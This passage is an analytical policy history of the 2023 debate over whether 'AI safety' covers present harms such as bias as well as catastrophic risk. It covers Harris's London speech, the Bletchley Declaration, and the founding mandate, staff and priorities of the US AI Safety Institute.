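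A more charitable reading is that a threat is existential for whatever it could destroy, so the word keeps the same meaning and only the victim changes. This fits the question "existential to whom?", which Harris had often asked, according to the White House note. The reading works for the older man, who could die without treatment, and for democracy, which could stop functioning. It works less well for the imprisoned father, whose family suffers but survives. Harris partly avoided this problem by saying that these harms "feel" existential. That is surely true of many victims, but it describes their experience rather than the size of the risk.

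Even on a charitable reading, Harris's argument offers no way to compare the two kinds of threat, though one could endanger a single life and the other billions. She said governments must manage both, but did not say they were equally grave.

The first step is also imprecise. A bioweapon that killed ten million people would be one of the worst disasters in history, but it would kill about one person in 800. Humanity would survive, so the disaster would be catastrophic but not existential under the strict definition.

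The word "existential" also leaves out many harms that the administration wanted to address. If a biased algorithm slightly raises the interest rate for thousands of borrowers, perhaps none of them will feel that their existence is at stake. Biden's order still asked regulators to consider bias in lending.

Harris could have reached her conclusion without the word "existential" by arguing that AI safety aims to prevent serious harm from AI, that discrimination and abuse are serious harms, and that AI safety therefore includes work on them. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend nearly this position in *What Is AI Safety?*. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and use of AI systems. They contrast this with the "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field mainly to disasters from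 future systems.

They judge a definition by whether it explains why the work people already call AI safety forms one field, and whether it helps reduce harm. On the first test, they note that philosophical work on whether machines would seek power has little obvious connection with technical work on detecting unusual inputs. The two belong together because both aim to prevent harm, and research on bias has that aim too. On the second, they argue that a field's boundaries affect which research gets priority and which experts policymakers consult.

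This second point fills a gap in the speech. Governments can agree that they should act on discrimination without calling it a safety problem. Biden had just acted on it this way, mostly through the civil rights sections of his order. The label matters if the issues called "safety" get the staff, the money and the seats at summits.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety leaves out parts of AI ethics, including much work on power and legitimacy. They also say that proposals for accountability aim mainly at justice for people whom AI has harmed. Someone whose benefits claim is refused may be owed an explanation even if it prevents no future mistake. So even a wide definition of safety would leave some of the concerns in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* to other fields.

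### The case for separate names

Some of the people most worried about catastrophic risk opposed the wider definition. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky wanted separate names for preventing that and for getting banks to make fair loans, saying it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, advised people to name the specific danger they meant, such as deepfakes.

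Albergotti also argued that no single body could attend to every effect of AI. He asked readers to imagine that the US agency responsible for preventing workplace injuries also had to stop discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions.

Albergotti also reported that an attendee of a March 2024 meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, feared that grouping bioweapons with disputes over content moderation would make safety look like what conservatives call "woke AI". The investor Mike Solana was already making that attack, telling Albergotti that the confusion of terms benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion.

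The objection about precision is the easiest to answer, since "road safety" covers both seat belts and collapsing bridges, and engineers do not confuse the two. The objection about workload is stronger, especially for a new institute with few staff, although an institute can have separate teams. The political objection is the hardest to answer, because it applies whether or not the wide definition is correct. If enough legislators dislike one part of an institute's work, they may cut the rest as well.

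Yudkowsky went further and guessed that people in the field of AI bias were widening the term "AI safety" to stop efforts to prevent human extinction. He offered no evidence of this motive, and it is a poor fit for Harris, who began her speech with catastrophic threats and called for global action on them.

Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House work on the Blueprint, answered that safety had always been a broad term and that Britain was trying to narrow it. She cited Harris's speech as proof of a US policy that covered young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers. Harris mentioned none of these in London, although she spoke of workers' rights and consumer protection in general.

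Albergotti gave a different history, in which a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term for most of the previous decade. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, offers some evidence for Nelson's side. The largest group of papers was about systems that fail when their data contain noise or unusual cases. Others dealt with deliberate attacks on models, poor monitoring and unsafe exploration by learning systems, and only some discussed existential risk directly.

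This does not quite settle the dispute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" picks up a lot of ordinary engineering research. They acknowledge that they left out the online forums where many people concerned about catastrophe publish. Their review shows that safety research covered much more than extinction, but it provides less evidence about whether that research included discrimination.

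They also give three reasons against equating safety with existential risk. Doing so may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public a false picture of the field, and create resistance to safety measures among people who do not believe the predictions. The third reason is similar to the worry about "woke AI" because a narrow definition can lose political support too.

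### Accumulated harms and shared methods

One argument for joining the two groups is that present harms may add up to a catastrophe. Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions interact and gradually weaken institutions until an event that a healthy society could have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the familiar picture of a sudden disaster caused by an extremely capable AI, which she calls the "decisive" hypothesis.

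She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become easy targets for criminals. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people believe the false stories already in circulation, governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

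Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. She also answers the objection that such a process is too complex to predict, arguing that this is a reason to monitor it.

The scenario makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how likely it is, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test it. The collapse also starts with a huge cyberattack, one of the two catastrophic threats Harris named. So the scenario may be better evidence that present harms make a catastrophe harder to survive than that they could cause one alone.

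The argument supports Harris's position most strongly on disinformation, which damages the institutions a country needs in an emergency. It offers little support in the case of the woman whose partner threatens her with fake images, and Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. It would also be strange if that woman's claim to protection depended on whether her abuse could contribute to the collapse of civilisation.

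A second argument is that both kinds of harm call for similar work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, point out that safety and ethics researchers both try to make opaque models understandable and to keep people in charge of complex systems. Someone other than the developer should also test both the biased hospital software described earlier and a model that might help design a weapon, and somebody has to be accountable for the results.

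But the tests have little in common. An auditor of the hospital software needs patient records, while a tester checking whether a model could help with weapons needs biologists who can judge how useful its answers would be to an attacker. Kasirzadeh also recommends centralised international control for decisive risks, as with nuclear weapons, but a network of bodies watching particular sectors for accumulative ones. Her work is therefore a good reason for governments to care about both kinds of risk, but a weaker reason to give both to one institute.

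### Objections from the other side

People who studied present harms also had doubts about the speech. Before the summit, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Nelson had argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (Science, 2023) that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which looks at an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For the hospital software, that would mean examining how staff use the score and whether patients can challenge it, as well as correcting the calculation. Harris moved some way towards this view. The White House note lists questions she wanted developers to face, including whose interests a system serves and "who has been at the table". But a government can recognise more harms and still let the same technical experts choose the tests.

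Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, raised a similar worry two weeks after the speech in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023). He called it smart politics to put both camps under one name, but thought the name would limit the remedies. He drew on political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of how the Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless violence". In her account, this promise made lawful state violence look legitimate and turned reform into modernising police procedure. Chen feared that "safe AI" would similarly leave activists with audits, standards and reports, but no way to challenge companies' constant data collection or their power over workers.

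Chen had a point about Biden's order, which consists largely of guidance, reports and evaluations. His historical comparison is less convincing as a prediction, because calling a harm a safety problem can also justify strong measures, such as banning unsafe medicines and grounding unsafe aircraft. The order was mild mainly because a president's powers are limited, and using a word other than "safety" would not have changed that.

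Later studies suggest that the speech did little to bring safety and ethics researchers together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that about 83 percent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had work matching keywords from both fields, but the links between the fields depended on a small number of people and papers.

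In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used an AI model to score the full text of more than 3,500 papers on how far they engaged with the other field. It classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Only 59 papers seriously tried to connect the two fields, while 32 were openly hostile and 72 acknowledged the other side without dealing with the disagreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this last approach, which they call compartmentalised coexistence, can look like unity. They favour joint work on shared problems, but add that merging the communities may be neither feasible nor desirable, because separate groups can pursue different lines of inquiry.

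The speech resembles compartmentalised coexistence in some ways. Harris placed present harms and frontier risk side by side and said that governments must manage both, but she did not say what an official should do when the two compete for the same staff or money.

### Reactions in London

Some British executives and legislators thought Washington was trying to overshadow Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's summit. MacAskill and Coulter (2023) reported for Reuters in *US Vice President Harris calls for action* that Harris had invited research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy, which meant some guests might have to leave Bletchley Park early. Sachin Dev Duggal, founder of the London firm Builder.ai, told them that this undermined the summit's core focus. British officials denied any concern and said they wanted more voices in the debate, though a source in the technology department admitted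 that "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early."

There was some rivalry between the two governments. Sunak had announced a British safety institute the week before and billed it as a world first. In *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, Stickings described the US institute as an imitation and quoted a White House official who said the speech was meant to "re-assert US global leadership on AI". Sunak still praised the speech in public, calling it "incredibly significant" when Harris visited Downing Street that evening.

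Harris's message was close to what many campaigners had been asking for. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the main British and American trade union federations, sent Sunak an open letter. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes it at length. The signatories complained that the summit was closed, focused too much on speculation about remote existential risks, and had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. Their examples of harm included algorithms that fire workers and police forces that use discredited software to predict crime.

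The campaigners also wrote that making AI "truly safe" meant tackling these problems, and that doing so would lay the foundations for managing future risks. They were already using "safe" in Harris's sense two days before she spoke. Their claim about future risks was more practical than Kasirzadeh's argument about collapse, because a government that learns to audit hiring software gains inspectors, legal powers and experience, some of which it could use on more dangerous systems.

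The Spectator's columnist called the speech "impressively rubbish". He thought Harris had fallen back on the civil rights language of her earlier career, even though the issue is sometimes that a badly programmed technology might kill everyone. He also predicted that AI would become partisan, with Elon Musk and the technology-minded right worrying about extinction, and Harris and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, treating that worry as a cover for what they saw as the real problem, bias. That was unfair to Harris, who had called the catastrophic threats profound "without question". But he saw early that listeners might think a speech meant to address all of AI's risks was taking a side.

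### The Bletchley Declaration

The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a joint statement at the summit on 1 November, the day Harris spoke. Diplomats usually settle such texts in advance, so the wording is better evidence of what governments already accepted than of any effect her speech had.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments acknowledged that AI already affects housing, jobs, health and justice, and poses significant risks there. They listed human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and other concerns, and called all of them "critically important". "Safety" is one item in that list, as it was one of seven traits in NIST's framework. They then turned to the "particular safety risks" of frontier AI, the subject of most of their specific commitments.

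| | Present harms | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Examples given | Threats to human rights, bias, loss of privacy, deceptive content | Misuse, loss of control, dangers in cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Urgency | "Critically important", with a "necessity and urgency" of addressing them | Potentially "catastrophic", and "especially urgent" to understand |
| Agreed action | Welcome and use existing international forums and initiatives | Build shared scientific evidence, develop risk-based policies and safety tests, support a research network, hold further summits |

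The governments accepted Harris's second step, that present harms also demand action, but not all of her third. They did not define safety as covering the full spectrum of risk, and they reserved the new agenda for frontier AI. Disinformation appears as both a present harm and a frontier risk, because the governments also worried that frontier systems could amplify it.

The discussions at Bletchley Park went somewhat further than the agreed text. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants wanted current harms tackled with "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks. Some suggested that AI's wider effects on society might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Others disagreed about which risks should come first. The summary was the host's account and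 did not bind the other governments.

Harris repeated her message in the summit's first session on 2 November and told reporters afterwards that she believed it had been well received (Green, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*). The chair's summary gives her some support, but it also traces the point to a speech on 26 October, where Sunak called for action on immediate harms alongside work on frontier AI. British officials described their own institute as exploring everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control. The two governments were therefore closer than Nelson's contrast between a broad American approach and a narrow British one suggests.

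The summit's practical results were narrower than its discussions. Several countries and the leading companies agreed that governments should be involved in testing the next generation of models before release. The countries also backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement.

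## The founding documents of the US AI Safety Institute

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the White House, the Commerce Department and NIST gave descriptions of the new US AI Safety Institute (AISI) that differed on present harms. The White House included algorithmic discrimination and privacy. The Commerce Department, which was to run the institute through NIST, named neither. NIST sought people with expertise in fairness but listed no task on it. Biden's order had not mentioned an institute and no Act of Congress had created one, so these announcements were the main public account of the subjects and tasks the government had given it.

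### Three descriptions in two days

*Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the White House fact sheet for the London speech, describes AISI most fully. The institute would put NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into practice by creating guidelines, tools and benchmarks for "evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities", and would run evaluations itself, including red-teaming. It would also write technical guidance for regulators considering new rules or enforcement. That guidance would cover how to authenticate human-made content, watermark AI-generated content, find and reduce harmful algorithmic discrimination, make systems transparent and protect privacy.

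The institute would test for dangerous capabilities itself but would address discrimination mostly by advising others. Suppose a bank's lending software rejects women more often than men who are equally likely to repay. The institute would not investigate the bank, but it might publish a method for measuring the gap. A regulator such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could then use that method to write a rule or bring a case.

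This arrangement gave the institute's work on discrimination a possible route into binding rules. Its work on dangerous capabilities had no obvious equivalent, since no federal regulator had clear power to stop the release of a frontier model. But even for discrimination, nothing would happen to the bank unless a second agency chose to act, and Biden could only encourage the independent regulators. Still, the White House had promised more than the order required, because the order gave NIST no task specifically about discrimination.

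The Commerce Department's announcement of the same day, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), has a different emphasis. AISI would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would help develop standards for safety, security and testing, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments where researchers could evaluate "emerging AI risks and address known impacts". Known impacts could include those of a biased hiring tool, but the department did not explain the phrase or name any present harm other than fake content.

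The third description appeared in the Federal Register on 2 November. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST invited organisations to join a group that would help it develop ways of measuring AI systems, again "particularly" the most advanced ones. It listed 17 areas of expertise it wanted, including fairness, responsible AI, red-teaming, economics, psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits and abilities) and "socio-technical methodologies", the approach that Lazar and Nelson had recommended before the summit. "AI Safety" was another of the 17, separate from fairness. Because the term was also in the name of the whole institute, NIST was using it in both a narrow and a wide sense in the same notice.

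NIST also gave the consortium nine tasks, none of which mentions fairness, bias or discrimination. One was to develop benchmarks for capabilities "that could potentially cause harm", which might cover a chatbot that gives women worse career advice as well as one that helps with a pathogen. Two tasks mention privacy-preserving machine learning, and another was to study how people understand and use AI in different settings. An expert on fairness could have contributed to several of these tasks, but would have had to make the case for working on discrimination.

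| Subject | White House fact sheet | Commerce Department announcement | NIST's consortium notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced models | Tests and benchmarks for "dangerous capabilities" | The main focus of evaluation | The main focus of measurement, with benchmarks for harmful capabilities |
| Discrimination | Guidance for regulators | No mention | "AI Fairness" among the skills, but not among the tasks |
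| Privacy | Guidance for regulators | No mention | Part of two tasks |
| Synthetic content | Guidance on watermarks and on authenticating human-made content | Standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Guidance and tools for authenticating digital content |
| Other present harms | Guidance on transparency | Unspecified "known impacts" | Research on how people engage with AI |

Synthetic content is the only present harm that all three agencies assigned the institute to work on. The order had already covered it in the chapter on safety and security, and fake images and recordings come from the same kind of large model that the institute was to evaluate.

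The differences may partly reflect the audiences. The fact sheet accompanied a speech about widening the meaning of safety, while the Commerce Department timed its announcement for Secretary Gina Raimondo's visit to a summit on frontier AI. But the department would also hire the staff and set their work, so its version was probably the better guide to what they would do.

NIST's staff still spoke about present harms. In its call for members, NIST (2023) quoted its director, Laurie Locascio, who wanted "impacted communities" to work with companies and government, and Elham Tabassi, a senior NIST scientist, who hoped AI would benefit everyone "in a safe and equitable way". The call lists fewer skills than the formal notice and omits fairness. This probably means little, because NIST presented the list as examples and kept responsible AI and socio-technical methods on it.

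### The consortium's members and priorities

NIST accepted complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis, so it did not pick members to balance the two research communities. Each member had to sign a research contract with NIST, called a consortium agreement, and was expected to contribute expertise, data, models, infrastructure, or space for researchers and events. A frontier developer could offer a model to test, while a small rights group could usually offer only expertise.

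More than 200 organisations had joined the consortium when Raimondo launched it in February 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. The initial list from NIST (2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Apple and Bank of America, with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US trade union federation, as a provisional member. NIST also lists the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, announced that it had joined and argued that technological tools are only as "strong and fair" as the rules that guide them. Raimondo told reporters that the institute could not work "in a bubble separate from industry and what's happening in the real world", FedScoop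 reported.

The Commerce Department announced priorities for the consortium that were narrower than its membership: red-teaming, capability testing, risk management, safety and security, and watermarks for synthetic content. By July 2024 the consortium had 280 members and had just started several task forces. In an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, gave biosecurity, safeguards, and adoption of the AI Risk Management Framework as examples (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024).

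A civil rights group could use the task force on the framework to raise concerns about discrimination, because fairness is one of the framework's seven traits. But NIST had offered members dialogue and shared research projects, and its notice gave them no say in which models the institute tested or what it tested them for.

### The people in charge

Raimondo appointed Kelly and Tabassi in February 2024, and both had experience with present harms. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* credits Kelly, a lawyer and White House economic adviser, with leading the order's work on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. Tabassi had led the development of the AI Risk Management Framework.

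The U.S. Department of Commerce named the rest of the first leadership team in April, in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

| Person | Post | Main job | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Run the institute and coordinate with other agencies | White House adviser on technology and financial regulation |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Lead the main technical programs | NIST scientist who led work on the risk framework |
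| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Design and run tests of frontier models | Former head of a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models follow human intentions |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Shape and explain the strategy | Social anthropologist who had managed defence and intelligence research |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Bring in civil society groups | Political philosopher at Stanford University |
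| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Work with other countries on tests and standards | Specialist in technology's social effects and former adviser to the UN human rights office |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Manage staff and operations | Lawyer and Commerce Department manager |

Conrad Stosz became head of policy in August, according to Washington AI Network's *U.S. AI Safety Institute's Elizabeth Kelly on U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024).

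The team included people from both research communities, but they had different kinds of work. Christiano, the specialist in frontier risk, was responsible for the tests, and the department told him to concentrate on "capabilities of national security concern". The anthropologist, the philosopher and the specialist in social effects handled strategy, outreach and diplomacy. Tabassi was an exception, since she oversaw technical programs. In Christiano's title, "Head of AI Safety", the term "AI safety" also had its narrower sense, because his job description covered neither discrimination nor privacy.

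Reich described the tests more broadly. In Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024), he said good standards for red-teaming could help answer whether someone can use a model to design a weapon of mass destruction, whether it can break into a company's or government's systems, and whether it will "amplify bias and discrimination". He wanted the government to reduce "existing harms" as well as new risks from powerful models, and warned against repeating the experience of social media, where governments had been slow to respond to lost privacy, disinformation and sexual images of children. Of these officials, Reich came closest to turning Harris's argument into a program of tests, though designing the tests was not his job.

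### The dispute over Paul Christiano

Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's preferences between its answers. He also launched an early program for outside testing of frontier models. In March 2024, before the department announced his appointment, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it.

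They objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others, and to longtermism, the view about the distant future that the Stochastic Parrots authors had attacked. Many effective altruists consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. Staff reportedly feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone, and the choice reportedly came directly from Raimondo.

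In December 2023, before the complaint, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had criticised NIST for a lack of transparency about research grants it planned in connection with the institute. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank that VentureBeat linked to effective altruism. Staff who already worried about the movement's influence may therefore have seen the appointment as further evidence of it.

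It is hard to know how widespread the opposition was. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation", but did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, defended Christiano's appointment. He told VentureBeat that Biden's order gave NIST work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". On X he added that the order's tight deadlines required quick hiring. But he also sympathised with the scientists, because NIST's measurement research had always been "highly grounded" and the agency was now trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks". NIST can check a thermometer against a known temperature, but it has no known case of a model helping to cause a pandemic against which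 to check its evaluations. Kaushik said he hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment drove away NIST's best scientists.

The objection is weak if it is about competence, since few people had more experience with the kind of testing the order required. It is stronger if it is about priorities, because someone who thinks catastrophe matters most may spend little time on bias. But the department had written a national security focus into the job, so another head of AI safety would have had much the same instructions.

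Raimondo and Locascio did not mention the dispute in the April announcement. Raimondo called the new leaders "the best in their fields". Locascio said they would help build "measurement science", NIST's traditional work, which the worried staff reportedly wanted to protect.

### The strategic vision of May 2024

The institute published its own statement of purpose on 21 May 2024, as an international AI summit opened in Seoul. According to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), AISI's role was to develop AI safety as a science and get more organisations to practise it. Its work was to cover "the spectrum of risks", which included threats to individual rights as well as to public safety and national security.

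This definition is close to Harris's, since a risk to individual rights could include a wrongful arrest after a false face match or a loan refused because of the applicant's race. So her framing was still part of the institute's official purpose six months after the speech. "Individual rights" was also clearer than "known impacts", the phrase in the Commerce Department's first announcement.

The department described the rest of the plan in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. It starts from two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute's three goals were to

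1. advance the science of AI safety;
2. articulate, demonstrate and disseminate its practices; and
3. support institutions, communities and coordination around it.

The three goals could apply to almost any harm. An institute could pursue them all by studying the biased hospital software described earlier, publishing a good method for auditing it and helping hospitals share their results. The choice between harms depended on the institute's target problems and planned work, which the department described more specifically. The department highlighted the lack of standard measurements for frontier AI, underdeveloped testing methods, and limited coordination within and between countries. The institute would test "advanced models and systems" for "potential and emerging risks", write guidelines on evaluation and reducing risks, and do technical research.

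The mission therefore included individual rights, but the department did not connect any particular activity to them. Testing for "potential and emerging" risks also suggests looking for harms that have not happened yet or are only beginning. Raimondo said she wanted the rules for AI to come from societies that uphold "human rights, safety, and trust", which again lists rights and safety separately.

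A focus on advanced models can include discrimination. Testers could give a chatbot thousands of requests for salary advice that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the figures it suggests for men and women. This would test a frontier model for a present harm, and it would fit Reich's third question. But the focus excludes the hospital's scoring software, however many patients it harms, because that software is not an advanced general-purpose model.

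Other parts of NIST remained responsible for much of the work on simpler systems like this one, which the AI Risk Management Framework also covers. In early 2025, Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a commentary in favour of keeping AISI, said that its parent agency, NIST, dealt with bias and misinformation, while AISI's staff were mostly people worried about catastrophic risk. The commentator had reason to stress this contrast, because he wanted to persuade Republicans that AISI was not "woke" and thought the Biden administration's definition of safety was "hopelessly broad". But his description fits the duties the department had given Christiano.

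Under this arrangement, the full-spectrum framing described NIST as a whole better than it described the AI Safety Institute. This doesn't necessarily mean that NIST neglected present harms, since a single agency could sensibly have one group for frontier models and another for bias.

### What Kelly meant by a "really broad view"

Kelly publicly accepted the broad definition, telling TIME that "we take a really broad view" when asked what AI safety meant to her (*Elizabeth Kelly*, 5 September 2024). She distinguished risks of "the here and now", such as threats to privacy and harm from synthetic content, from risks to national security and public safety. She did not mention discrimination, but TIME had condensed the interview, so the omission is only weak evidence about her priorities.

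Kelly had been more precise about the institute's limits at CSIS on 31 July. Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked whether AISI focused on the most advanced AI rather than older systems, such as those that recognise cats in pictures. She said it did. Part of Biden's order, she said, was about how people apply AI, and when a company uses it to decide on a loan or a job, "we have existing regulators that have authorities to bring to bear". AISI concentrated on "the underlying frontier models".

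The two interviews are compatible because Kelly wanted the institute to focus on frontier models but consider a broad range of harms they might cause. Privacy and fake content fit that scope because a large model can directly leak personal data or produce a fake image. A biased lending decision usually comes from a bank's own system, or from the way the bank uses someone else's, so she left it to the bank's regulators.

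There were good reasons for this choice. Regulators already knew the law on lending and hiring and could punish violations, while AISI was small and could not. AISI was also building the ability to test new models, which the government had largely lacked. But the arrangement depended on regulators having the technical methods to detect a biased algorithm, and the White House had promised in November that AISI would help supply them. At CSIS, Kelly did not mention guidance on discrimination among the institute's recent or forthcoming work.

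Kelly widened the frontier focus to include smaller models, though only those with new capabilities. The order's reporting duty depended on how much computing power developers used in training, but she said AISI was interested in any model whose abilities had improved substantially. Her examples included OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Sonnet model from Anthropic.

Companies did not have to follow the institute's guidance. Kelly expected them to cooperate because an accident would damage their business and because they had promised to let outsiders test their models. Allen suggested, and Kelly agreed, that customers might add some pressure. For example, a bank's chief technology officer could read the guidance and ask Google or Microsoft to prove that the company had followed it. Such pressure works best when the fault would hurt the customer. A bank has a strong interest in software that resists hackers,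 but it may lose little when the software wrongly rejects a few applicants.

Synthetic content received more attention than any other present harm. Nextgov's *NIST's new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024) reports that Kelly made guidance on AI-generated content one of the institute's three "pillars", along with testing and with safety and security protocols. Researchers were to study watermarks, records of where content comes from, and ways to detect fakes. The institute's plans therefore covered Harris's example of a woman threatened with explicit deepfakes, but mostly left out her example of an older man who lost his healthcare because of a faulty algorithm.

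In *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, a former senior policy adviser at AISI, said the early mandate had a "real focus on national security and public safety risks". She named three subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and the use of models to develop other models in ways that might be harmful.

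Knight also explained that the institute defined risk much as NIST's framework does, by combining a harm's likelihood with its severity. That definition does not favour weapons over discrimination. A common error that is certain to harm a million people this year has the same expected number of victims as a disaster with a one in 1,000 chance of harming a billion. An official could still put the disaster first because it might be irreversible or because nobody else was working on it, but the reason would have to come from outside the formula. Much of AISI's reason for prioritising such disasters came from the order's emphasis on biosecurity and cybersecurity.

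When TIME asked how a Trump presidency would affect the institute, Kelly called the science of AI safety "a fundamentally bipartisan issue" and said that Americans were united in wanting to prevent malicious uses that could harm national security and public safety. She did not mention the present harms she had named earlier in the interview, perhaps because she expected less agreement on them.

### The request to include real-world harms

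Eight days after TIME published the interview, the AI Safety Institute's leaders and staff heard from academics and civil society groups at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey. Alondra Nelson, who had defended the broad meaning of safety after Harris's speech, moderated the session with Christine Custis, a fellow in Nelson's research group. Fifteen organisations took part, including Data & Society, Mozilla, RAND, Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which fights housing discrimination.

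The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) summarises the discussion without attributing remarks to individuals. The group observed that AI safety research and policy had focused on security. They agreed that security risks could have far-reaching consequences, but said AISI's work should "also include real-world harms emerging from current uses of AI". Some gave examples such as the failure of an AI system that helps run a water supply, or bias in language models, which they thought might become more dangerous if nobody dealt with it. This last point resembles Kasirzadeh's argument that small harms can accumulate.

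The participants' request implies that they did not think the mission published in May was guiding AISI's work. AISI had already committed itself to "the spectrum of risks", including individual rights, and the session's recommendation used almost the same phrase. The participants also asked the institute to clarify its mission and how it would carry it out. But these requests are limited evidence of what AISI was doing. The session was preparation for a November meeting of safety institutes from several countries, its host had a known position in the debate, and some participants may only have wanted to keep present harms on the agenda.

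The group also questioned testing a model by itself. One participant said safety depends on how a model interacts with people and its surroundings, and is not a property of the model itself. For instance, a language model might accurately summarize a patient's record, but a hospital could still cause harm by letting staff use the summary in place of an examination. The group therefore recommended testing both what models can do and what happens where people use them. This would have been a much larger change than adding bias to a list of test questions, because Kelly had left most uses of AI to other agencies.

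The participants wanted more kinds of experts to design the tests, including anthropologists and linguists. Kelly had told Washington AI Network in August that ethicists and anthropologists already worked on her team. The participants also asked for a global system for reporting harm from AI, with standard forms and a shared database that independent researchers could analyse. Some thought the government, instead of asking civil society only to describe harms, should examine how AI and the debate about its safety were changing who held power.

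## The rules for the federal government's own use of AI

Federal officials wrote binding rules for the government's own use of AI. Biden asked for them in section 10.1(b) of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 150 days to set minimum practices for government uses of AI "that impact people's rights or safety". Where appropriate, OMB was to draw on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework. Both were voluntary, so this made parts of them compulsory for federal agencies.

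The White House announced OMB's draft on 1 November 2023, in the same fact sheet as the AI Safety Institute. OMB received just over 200 submissions by the 5 December deadline, according to its response to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, the last day Biden had allowed.

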